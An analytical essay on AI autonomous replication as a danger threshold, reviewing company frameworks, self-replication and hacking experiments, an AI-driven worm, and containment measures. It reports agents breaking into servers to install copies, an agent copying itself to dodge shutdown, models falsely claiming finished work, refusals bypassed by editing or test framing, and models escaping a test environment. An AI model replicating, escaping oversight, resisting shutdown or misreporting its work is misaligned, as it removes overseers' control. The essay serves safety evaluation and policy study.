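Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 definition of autonomous replication doesn't require a model to escape from its developer's servers, although discussions of the topic often focus on escape. They deliberately left out self-exfiltration, a model's ability to copy its own weights out of its developer's systems, because they wanted the threshold to limit risk even if someone had leaked or stolen the weights. The system might then have ready access to its weights, and malicious people could fine-tune it to get better at replicating.

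Autonomous replication was a practical concern in 2023. LLaMA's weights had leaked that year, and one of the test tasks was to download its smallest version and fine-tune it to handle longer texts.

One of the researchers also drafted a more concrete version of the threshold. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a machine for running code, a copy of its own weights and software, and some money. It must then earn more than it spends, rent more computing power and set up replicas with roughly the same resources it started with. It must also be plausibly hard to shut down, because it either hides its traces well or can get computing power from several kinds of source.

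The draft was tentative, and its author simplified the problem so that a laboratory could test it. The system only has to go from one copy to a few, on the assumption that it could then make many more. It has to cope with the sort of changes that might happen in a year, such as a website closing or a new test for telling humans from bots, but not with banks everywhere demanding that customers appear in person. Where a realistic test would be illegal or dangerous, the testers assume conditions that favour the system. A system could therefore pass the test and still fail in the real world, but that is safer than failing a system that could replicate there.

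Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can provide nearly everything on that list of starting conditions. A hosted model can't replicate independently until it escapes its developer's systems or someone steals it. Downloading an open-weight model removes that step, so the main remaining question is whether the model could support itself. ARA was therefore meant to measure how dangerous a model would be after a leak as well as after an escape.

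### The first tests

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, each a language model connected to software that let it act. The software gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, the software carried it out and returned the result, and the model chose again. Three agents used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one used Anthropic's Claude. The simplest could only run commands on a computer, while the other three could also browse the web and delegate parts of a task to new agents.

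Each agent attempted 12 tasks. The easiest included finding a password in a set of files and listing the BBC's most-read articles. Harder ones included installing an open model on a rented server, stealing a student's university password with a phishing email, and the LLaMA task. The researchers supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks because the agents often failed to create their own.

People watched the runs and stepped in where an action might affect the outside world. In the phishing task, the student had consented to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails and simulated the replies. They also overrode refusals. If a model wrote that it could not complete a task, they changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and the model usually continued. The researchers were measuring the models' ability rather than their willingness, and ability is the relevant measure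 once people can remove refusals.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. They often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but did not recover when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the target, then used that person's details to personalise the email.

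All 12 tasks were easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should have been able to complete most or all of them. The failures were therefore good evidence that these agents were far from the threshold. Success would have been much weaker evidence of having reached it, because the tasks left out many of the difficulties of surviving in the real world.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that their reassuring result might not hold for long, because fine-tuning or better software could produce much more capable agents from the same models. They also did not think their tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models, such as one trained with 100 times as much effective computing power.

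### How replication entered official thresholds

Anthropic included autonomous replication in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that succeeded at half of a set of autonomy tasks would count as showing early signs of being able to replicate, and the company would have to apply its third level of safeguards.

OpenAI set the bar higher and attached a stronger consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, rated models from Low to Critical in four areas, including "model autonomy". A model could reach Critical in autonomy in any of three ways:

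- It could survive and replicate in the wild at a profit, without a person telling it how.
- It could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems despite the security in place.
- It could carry out AI research fully autonomously.

OpenAI would stop developing a model that was still rated Critical after OpenAI had added safeguards. It set the first two conditions because the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down, so "controlling the model would be very difficult". It also thought autonomy would help people misuse models on a large scale in ways that could evade countermeasures.

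Listing escape and survival separately made sense because they depend on different things. Better security at OpenAI can make it harder for a model to escape, but it does nothing to stop an escaped model from earning money and renting servers.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a framework with a similar threshold. A model would reach it by acquiring resources and using them to run and sustain extra copies of itself on rented hardware. In a statement at the AI summit in Seoul the same month, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union listed autonomous replication and adaptation, along with deception and getting around safeguards, among the ways a model might evade human oversight and pose severe risks.

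The Seoul statement specified replication without explicit human permission. Read literally, this excludes cases where a person downloads a model and tells it to spread, even though those copies could be just as hard to stop.

### Why companies moved it down the list

By early 2025 all three companies had changed their approach. Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, so reaching it would prompt more tests and preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind removed its replication threshold in February 2025 and added one for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. Both kept or added thresholds for models that could speed up AI research.

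OpenAI gave the most detailed explanation in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, meaning OpenAI measures it for each major release and prepares safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction) became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold.

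OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met five criteria. There had to be an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm had to be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It had to be new, meaning people couldn't have caused it with the tools of 2021, and it had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that self-improvement posed a distinct risk of a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities, but that it did not yet understand well enough how ARA would lead to severe harm.

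In 2023, OpenAI might have had to stop developing a model that could survive and replicate, but in 2025 its potential response was only to make autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) a Tracked Category.

OpenAI also narrowed the definition of ARA. To count, a model now had to replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together caused severe harm, all without using abilities from the Tracked Categories. Cybersecurity was one of those categories, and cybercrime had been one of the original definition's two examples of how a model could make money. A model that paid for its copies with ransomware might therefore count as a cybersecurity risk instead of ARA. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it excludes the most obvious source of illegal income from ARA.

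In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that autonomy was developing quickly and that a new benchmark showed models getting close to replication. He also thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that someone could describe in detail.

His second objection is more important. The original case for the threshold was that nobody could predict what a large, long-lived population of copies might do. That unpredictability also makes it hard to identify a path to harm, which OpenAI's first criterion requires. But a company can't prepare specific safeguards against an unspecified danger, and if vague worries were enough, almost any new ability could qualify as a threat. A reasonable compromise, roughly the one in Anthropic's checkpoint, would be to keep testing for replication and require general precautions, such as tighter security, when a model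 gets close to being able to do it.

There is also good reason to put self-improvement first, because a model can speed up AI research on its developer's own servers, with permission, long before it could keep itself running anywhere else. But this argument applies mainly to developers of leading hosted models, and less to a model whose weights are already public.

### Different definitions of replication

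"Replication" now covers abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the weights, the software and everything needed to run them, but the agent doesn't have to pay for or keep the machines.

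| Definition | Sets up copies | Obtains its own resources | Withstands opposition | Causes severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Required | Required | Must change strategy when one fails | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Required | Required, at a profit | Must survive in the wild | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Required | Required | Must resist shutdown | Required |
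| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A model could meet the last definition without coming close to meeting the third, so reports that a model "can self-replicate" mean little unless they specify which of these things the model did.

Some newer frameworks treat replication as one of several ways of losing control of a model. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which METR hosts on its website, lists self-replication alongside self-improvement, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control more broadly, as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer can't do any of these things to a downloaded copy, but the person running it usually can. Whether publishing weights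 counts as a loss of control therefore depends on whether the term refers to control by the developer or by the person running the copy.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. It promised to revise the framework but did not mention replication.

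Most of the changes were meant to prevent another escape or detect it quickly. OpenAI isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and from one another, and expanded its automatic monitoring. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it.

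By November OpenAI was training its leading models without live internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also tests whether the barriers hold by having its strongest models try to break out.

These precautions could prevent a hosted model from reaching the point where ARA would matter. But they would not help if someone stole the weights, the case the 2023 threshold was supposed to cover.

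### Lower limits for open-weight models

In November 2026 Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 without a published safety framework, worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, to write one for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance for models whose risky abilities approach or match those of the best available models.

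The red and yellow lines used for replication come from an existing, more general framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2026. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger precautions. The lines cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation.

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab used an earlier version of that general framework to sort 18 models into green, yellow and red zones. Most were in the green zone for self-replication, but several reasoning models were in the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment. Thirteen of the 18 already had public weights. If any of those thirteen was rated yellow, its developer could no longer control how people deployed it.

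Tse and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by making the decision before release. Since the general framework relies on hosted safeguards for yellow-zone models, they recommended different responses for open-weight ones:

| Zone | What the developer of an open-weight model should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, provided the risk is also acceptable for versions that people have modified or stripped of safeguards |
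| Yellow | Restrict or stage the release, for example by offering the model to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

They also wanted developers to set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because more people can modify an open-weight model and nobody oversees them all. Developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do through fine-tuning, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

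The guidance doesn't put a number on how much lower the limits should be. Developers are meant to weigh the model's abilities, who might misuse it and the conditions in which they would run it against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A country with good cyber defences could therefore accept a more capable model than one without them. This approach is realistic about risk, but it gives a company that wants to publish a lot of discretion to reach the answer it prefers. It is also hard to apply to weights that anyone can download, because the least prepared country gets the same model as the best prepared.

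Staging a release also restricts access only temporarily. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, but those restrictions ended on publication. A model still in the yellow zone at that point needs safeguards that survive tampering, and according to the framework, current ones often don't.

Replication gets less attention than these other risks. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their account of how open weights change AI risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk more than hosting the model does. They said they would add it if such evidence emerged.

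That may be a fair description of the evidence, but it fits poorly with the reasoning in the rest of their framework. If a lack of monitoring and easy fine-tuning justify stricter limits on cyberattacks and biological threats, they also justify stricter limits on replication. Kinniment and colleagues made much the same point in 2023, when they designed their threshold to hold after a leak. A developer that follows the 2026 guidance would suspend the release of a model that crossed the red line for loss of control, but would find little in the guidance to help it decide how far short of that line an open-weight model should stay.

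## What have the self-replication experiments shown?

Since December 2024, researchers have repeatedly got AI systems to set up working copies of themselves in laboratory experiments. By 2026, some systems were breaking into other machines and installing the copies there. But researchers told the systems to replicate, gave them access to the weights and left out defenders who might have stopped them. No system had to earn the money to keep its copies running, as full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would require.

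Most of the experiments used open-weight models, partly because an agent that runs on a hosted model normally can't access the weights it would need to copy.

### Copying files the agent already has

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two agents. One used Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both open-weight models with about 70 billion weights. They told each agent to replicate itself on the computer it was already using, then left it to work. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Because there were so few trials, Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%, and Qwen's from 60% to 98%.

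Each agent started in a folder that held its own weights and software, on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. The failed trials suggest that the task was a little harder than copying files the agent already had, because it also had to start a program to run the copied model and connect the rest of the software to it. Llama failed to do this in three trials, and at one point it set up a dummy program in place of the model. Another trial failed when an agent shut down the program running its own model.

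Still, people who download open-weight models routinely do this kind of installation. The experiment showed that an agent could do it too, but not that the agent could obtain a computer, pay for it or survive attempts to stop it. If the "red line" in the title means ARA, the title overstates the result.

The researchers also tested whether an agent could avoid shutdown. They added code that detected the shutdown command and told the agent to replicate first. The agent did so, and its copy kept running after the original stopped. A person had planned this escape, so it is weak evidence of what the model would do by itself.

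Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, made the task harder by requiring models to copy themselves onto a second machine that lacked some of the necessary software. They tested 32 models ten times each, and 11 succeeded at least once. Two of them succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three.

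To get the second machine, an agent had to send login details to a service that allocated it. Pan and colleagues called this step "resource acquisition", but they had put the login details and the service's address in the agent's instructions, and the machine was free.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that their models failed at many replication tasks. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. That may be right, but the Fudan agents also had considerable help, including ready-made scripts in their folder for starting both the model and the agent.

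### RepliBench's four parts

AISI's *RepliBench* covers much more of ARA, but tests the parts separately. It divides replication into four abilities and measures them with 20 sets of tasks, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. AISI tested seven leading models on these tasks in 2025.

| Ability | Example task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled with the more realistic defences |
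| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account, raise money, pass an identity check | Models handled cloud websites and cryptocurrency well and persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up copies across a network that can then do the same | Models struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled to set up agents that would keep running |

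On 15 of the 20 sets, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It reached that level on nine sets when tested on the hardest versions.

The poor results for replicating onto computers seem to conflict with the Fudan results, where much weaker models copied themselves. This is probably because the tasks differed. AISI expected agents to set up lasting copies from scratch, sometimes across several machines, while the Fudan agents could find and run existing scripts.

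Models have improved quickly on these tasks. On 11 of the 20 task sets, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Today's models would probably do better. AISI expected better image generation to help with the identity check, which involved faking a selfie and a matching identity card.

Like METR's 2023 tests, RepliBench is better at ruling out replication than at confirming it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate. Failures also need careful interpretation, because some models avoided tasks they seemed to find ethically dubious, or claimed to have finished work they had not started.

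### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required agents to break into a server before copying anything to it. The team worked at Palisade Research, a US non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, and included Jeffrey Ladish, who had predicted a wave of phishing after the LLaMA leak.

The researchers deliberately gave each target a website with one easy flaw. An agent that exploited the flaw could find login details for the server behind the site. The researchers named the target and instructed the agent to break in and install a complete copy of a model, its software and these instructions. The target already had processors that could run the model. Agents using open-weight models passed the installation to a second agent, because the whole job was too long for one agent to keep track of.

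The researchers counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs | Took control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
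| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |

Claude installed Qwen because it could not reach the servers that held its own weights. The 81% success rate therefore measures how well a hosted model can break into a machine and install an open-weight one. In the same setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

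The older Claude models' results complicate the objection that copying is the easy part. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took control of the server every time but seldom got the copied model to work. So installation can be harder than hacking when the server is easy to hack and nobody has prepared the installation. The models also got better at installation quickly, since Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4.

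Excluding refusals raises the success rates of some models substantially. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target. Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 27%. For an open-weight model, the rate without refusals is the better guide to what a determined user could achieve, because that user can get past them. The researchers found that calling the task a hacking contest or a safety test was sometimes enough.

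In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it started on. In some, it found the same model on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. The researchers had not suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Once weights are public, an agent does not have to copy them from machine to machine.

The researchers then checked whether the copies could also replicate. In one demonstration, they set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single set of instructions. It broke into the second and installed a copy, which broke into the third, and so on to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. But the researchers had arranged for each machine to find the next under the same name. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each step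 had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed only about once in 27 attempts.

### When would the copies multiply?

If each copy makes *n* attempts to replicate before someone shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it produces *n* × *p* new copies on average. The expected number of copies therefore grows from one generation to the next only if *n* × *p* is greater than 1.

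At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, a copy that made three attempts would on average only replace itself. The population would grow only if each copy made at least four. With four attempts, each copy would produce an average of 1.33 new copies, and the population would multiply by about 18 over ten generations. Even then, a population started by a single copy would die out about 43% of the time, because the first few copies might be unlucky.

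The 81% figure for *p* applies only to the first generation, because Opus 4.6 installs copies of Qwen, which must then make the next copies. Suppose Opus attacks 100 servers and installs 81 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If each copy makes four attempts with that model's 19% success rate, the population shrinks to about 62 copies in the next generation and 47 in the one after. Using 81% throughout would wrongly predict about 262 copies and then 850.

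Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did even worse in later tests, where the agent started from a copy that an earlier agent had installed. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step (9%) and 6 of 94 at the third (6%). At those rates, each copy would need at least 12 attempts at the second step and 16 at the third to produce one new copy on average. The agents took control of the target more often than at the first step, so installation was again the main difficulty.

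Opus itself could keep attacking new servers until Anthropic closed the account. If someone stole the weights of a model as capable as Opus, its copies might keep the higher success rate, but they would probably need more powerful machines, which are harder to find.

### A worm that runs on other people's machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. An ordinary worm exploits flaws its makers chose in advance, so people can stop it by fixing those flaws. This one uses an open-weight model to examine each machine and work out an attack, so if one flaw is fixed, it may try another. The researchers did not fine-tune the model. They did not name it either, but it dates from 2025 and fits on a single data-centre processor.

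The worm was released into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. In 15 runs of one week each, it took full control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and started copies of itself on 20.4. Some runs reached a seventh generation of copies.

Most attacks failed. About 44% gave the worm full control, and it started a copy in 88% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 39%. At that rate, the growth example would require three attempts per copy. The worm could make many more attempts than that, because the copies shared stolen passwords and retried machines where others had failed. Growth slowed as fewer easy targets remained.

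Most of the infected machines could not run the model, so they sent their requests to machines that could. The worm is designed to install the model on any infected machine with a suitable processor and use the owner's computing power. In the main runs, however, the researchers did not have enough hardware to equip each simulated network, so every copy used a pool of 30 processors that they supplied.

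Guan and colleagues tested the missing step, installing the model on a new machine, separately by giving the worm full access to the target from the start. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm installed a working model and started a copy of itself that used it. They concluded that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical". Their experiments support the claim that a worm can spread and that it can install the model on a new machine, but they did not show a worm spreading for a week on processors it had taken over itself.

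The researchers also gave the model a lot of help. Their software split each attack into stages, showed the model what it had already tried, supplied advice for the situation and included tools for installing copies. To repeat this, someone would have to build similar software, and the researchers withheld many of the details. But once built, the software can help the model exploit flaws disclosed after it was trained. Three machines had such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026, and the worm, given published information about them, took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

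### How far this is from ARA

The 2026 experiments come closer to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) than the Fudan ones, because the agents gained access to new machines by themselves. ARA can involve crime, so an agent could steal computing power instead of earning money to rent it. But this works only while the machines' owners don't notice, and nobody has tested how long copies could survive that way.

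| Experiment | Where the weights came from | How the agent got a new machine | Opposition it faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Its own folder | It stayed on the same one | A shutdown command, with a warning the researchers had arranged |
| Fudan, 2025 | Its own folder | The researchers supplied login details | Some separate shutdown tests |
| RepliBench | Test servers, with varying security | It bought computing from simulated services | Some separate tests of keeping access |
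| Palisade, 2026 | The first machine or Hugging Face | It broke into a server the researchers named | None |
| Worm, 2026 | The researchers | It found and broke into machines on one network | None |

These experiments mostly measured whether agents could replicate when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which an agent working on another task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. Air and colleagues, however, note that AISI found no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Whether a model would replicate unprompted matters little if a person wants it to spread, since that person can write the instructions.

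Real networks would make replication harder. Every machine in the worm experiment had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other machine. On a real network, many machines would be up to date, which would reduce *p* in the growth example. The owner could also divide the network so that an infected machine could contact only a few others, which would reduce *n*. Palisade's targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and real websites rarely expose the server's login details the way these did.

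An agent would also have to find machines that could run the model. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, but that doesn't show how many are in poorly protected machines an agent could reach. Air and colleagues think that only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have suitable processors, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle.

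If only one in ten servers that a copy tries were both vulnerable and able to run the model, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate would fall from 33% to about 3%, and each copy would need at least 31 attempts. That alone might not stop the model from spreading. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. At an hour each, 31 attempts would take little more than a day, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the example assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones would not be. Copies on the same network would compete for the same few vulnerable machines, and a well-protected server might resist every copy.

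Defenders could look for the transfer of about 119 gigabytes needed to copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and for the unusual processor load from running it. Companies that work with AI routinely move and run large models, so they could miss these signs. The worm also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to work through hundreds of steps for each target. Faster models would shorten that time. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, so its visibility in the laboratory is weak evidence that defenders would spot one designed to stay hidden.

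In *Import AI 467*, Clark suggested that people may need to release their own AI agents to fight such worms, much as white blood cells fight an infection. Promptly fixing known flaws and dividing up networks would also help, since these older defences work against any worm, whether or not it uses AI.

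## Does human copying make autonomous replication the wrong threshold?

People often explain the replication threshold by saying that a model able to copy itself has passed out of its developer's control. Leaks and open releases suggest an argument against that explanation:

1. Autonomous replication is a danger threshold because the developer's hosted safeguards stop applying once a model reaches it.
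2. Hosted safeguards stop applying to a copy as soon as someone else can run the weights.
3. People can steal, leak or publish a model's weights whether or not the model can replicate.
4. Autonomous replication therefore doesn't mark the point at which hosted safeguards stop applying, and is the wrong threshold.

Hosted safeguards depend on control of the weights, and people can copy weights without the model's help. Few people would dispute either point, so the argument depends on whether losing those safeguards is what makes replication dangerous.

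### Four models compared

The table uses the limited kind of replication that laboratories have tested, in which an agent installs a working model on another machine. Full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would also require the agent to support itself.

| | Tests had not shown replication | Tests had shown replication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controlled the weights | GPT-4, 2023 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 |
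| Other people had the weights | LLaMA, 2023 | Qwen3.6-27B, 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic could filter requests to GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and ban users. Meta and Alibaba could do neither for private copies of LLaMA and Qwen3.6-27B, because the people running those copies had the weights. The models' ability to replicate themselves did not affect how much control the companies had.

The LLaMA leak shows that a developer can lose the safeguards that depend on controlling a model's weights even if the model can't replicate itself. Nobody seems to have tested LLaMA for replication when it leaked, but Kinniment and colleagues found that agents built on the much stronger GPT-4 were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). LLaMA is an imperfect example because Meta's only such safeguard at the time was its control over who received the model, but Meta also lost the chance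 to add filters or monitoring later.

A model can pass a replication test while its hosted safeguards still apply. Claude Opus 4.6 set up working copies in most of Palisade's runs, but they were copies of Qwen, not of itself, and Anthropic could have closed the account at any point. Similarly, *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI still held the weights, however, and could stop them.

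Air and colleagues showed that Qwen3.6-27B could copy its own weights. In the demonstration across four countries, the researchers ended the chain of copies themselves. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the last copy was still working and, according to the team, could have attacked more systems. Alibaba had already given up its hosted safeguards by publishing the weights, so the model's ability to replicate did not weaken those safeguards further.

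The ability to replicate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hosted safeguards to stop applying. If Claude escaped, they would no longer apply to the escaped copy, but escaping would require access to its weights and a gap in Anthropic's security as well as the ability to replicate.

If the right-hand column required full ARA, it would be empty, because no model has shown that it can pay for its copies and keep them running against opposition. LLaMA would still be an example of hosted safeguards lapsing without ARA. We would have no example of safeguards surviving ARA, but the reasoning that they can is sound, because a model that could support itself elsewhere would remain subject to its developer's filters and bans until its weights got out.

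### Does this affect the original case for ARA?

Kinniment and colleagues designed their threshold to hold even after a leak, so they did not base it on the loss of hosted safeguards. They also wrote that a large population of copies could add to the harm from systems that people had deliberately set up to cause damage, as well as from systems acting against everyone's wishes. The fact that people can copy a model first is therefore not an objection to their threshold.

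Human copying does weaken another part of Kinniment and colleagues' case. They contrasted a model that could replicate with one whose running time and number of copies people could limit. The developer of an open-weight model can no longer set those limits once it publishes the weights. OpenAI can't know how many copies of gpt-oss-120b will still be running in five years. The copies' owners can already fine-tune them, write better software for them and buy faster computers, which are among the things Kinniment and colleagues feared copies would do for themselves.

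Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would add copies that keep running when nobody wants them to. This danger is narrower than a general loss of control. Whether it deserves its own threshold depends on how much harder these copies would be to deal with than copies that people run.

### Copies that people run and copies that support themselves

| | A person runs the copy | The copy supports itself |
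|---|---|---|
| Who can the law deter or punish? | The person running it, if investigators can identify them | Whoever launched it, if anyone did, though the copies may carry on |
| Who pays? | The person, or a victim whose computer the person is using | The copy, from its earnings or with stolen computing |
| Who can stop it? | The person, or anyone who can arrest them or cut off their machines | The people who control each machine, if they can find the copies faster than new ones appear |
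| What limits the numbers? | How many people want a copy and can run one | Income, suitable machines and opposition |

Deterrence is the clearest difference between the two columns. Fear of being identified keeps some image offenders away from hosted models, and the prospect of punishment can also deter someone from launching a self-supporting copy. But arresting that person after the launch doesn't shut the copy down. Deterrence is much weaker against hackers whose own government protects or employs them, so in those cases the columns differ less than they appear to.

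The cost of computing also limits the number of human-run copies. At $1.50 an hour, the price one LLaMA user quoted in 2023, a rented processor running all month costs about $1,100. A person who wants a thousand copies running continuously needs $1.1 million a month and a reason to keep spending it. A self-supporting copy would have to cover its own $1,100. If copies could do that, no person's budget would limit their number. Otherwise they would need stolen computing, and each theft would risk detection by another victim.

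An arrest can end a human-run campaign, even a very active one. The person or small team behind the Cairn attacks targeted 19 organisations, but they were a single point of failure. A self-supporting population of copies would have no single point of failure unless the copies depended on a shared server or account. To stop it, defenders would have to bring the average number of successful new copies per existing copy below one and keep it there, which might take cooperation between many companies and countries.

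Estimates of how fast a population of AI copies could grow depend heavily on the supply of targets. Palisade built a public simulator that combines its measured success rates and copying times and assumes that targets never run out. In this scenario, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. At that rate, within a day there would be more copies than the 15 to 20 million data-centre processors that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years, so real growth would slow long before then.

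The number of copies also matters more for some harms than others. A ransomware operation can attack more victims with more copies, but someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one copy for a short time. A threshold based on self-supporting populations therefore fits cybercrime much better than biological weapons, which may be the more serious danger from a freely copied model.

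The comparison also depends on how much time passes. Suppose a thousand people run copies of a harmful model, and half of those still running it lose interest every six months. After three years, about 16 copies remain. If a single self-supporting copy started a population that grew by 10% a month, that population would overtake the human-run copies after about 33 months and reach about 31 by the end of the third year. If it shrank by 10% a month instead, it would probably disappear within the first year. So self-supporting copies could eventually matter more than human-run ones, but only if they can grow against opposition, and no experiment has tested whether they can.

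So far, people have directed nearly all documented misuse of open models. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals automating familiar hacking techniques than about AI escaping human control. That priority is reasonable today, but it doesn't settle what a threshold should detect, because a threshold is supposed to give warning before harm occurs.

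### What if a person hands over control?

The distinction between human-run and self-supporting copies is less clear in practice, because a person can start a copy and then leave it alone, much as the Cairn attackers often did. Someone might do this out of malice, or because an agent that never waits for approval is more convenient.

People can also give a model the help it needs to start replicating. In AISI's tests of replication skills, models failed the identity check. A person could pass that check once, open the accounts, deposit some money and have no further involvement. A model's inability to open an account therefore doesn't show that it can't replicate.

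An experiment by Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, gives a small example of control passing to a model. CBS News reported that Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its instructions and convincing it that it was in a secure test environment. The altered Kimi would explain how to build a bomb but wouldn't help plan a bombing. It then wrote instructions for an assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher, said that in theory a model in this state "could spawn a swarm of self-improving jailbroken agents".

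The assistant in Mindgard's experiment was the same model with different instructions, and CBS News describes no copying to other machines and no improvement in the model's skills. The experiment does show that a model can write some harmful instructions for other agents, so a person doesn't have to write them all. It also shows that testing a model's first answer may not be enough.

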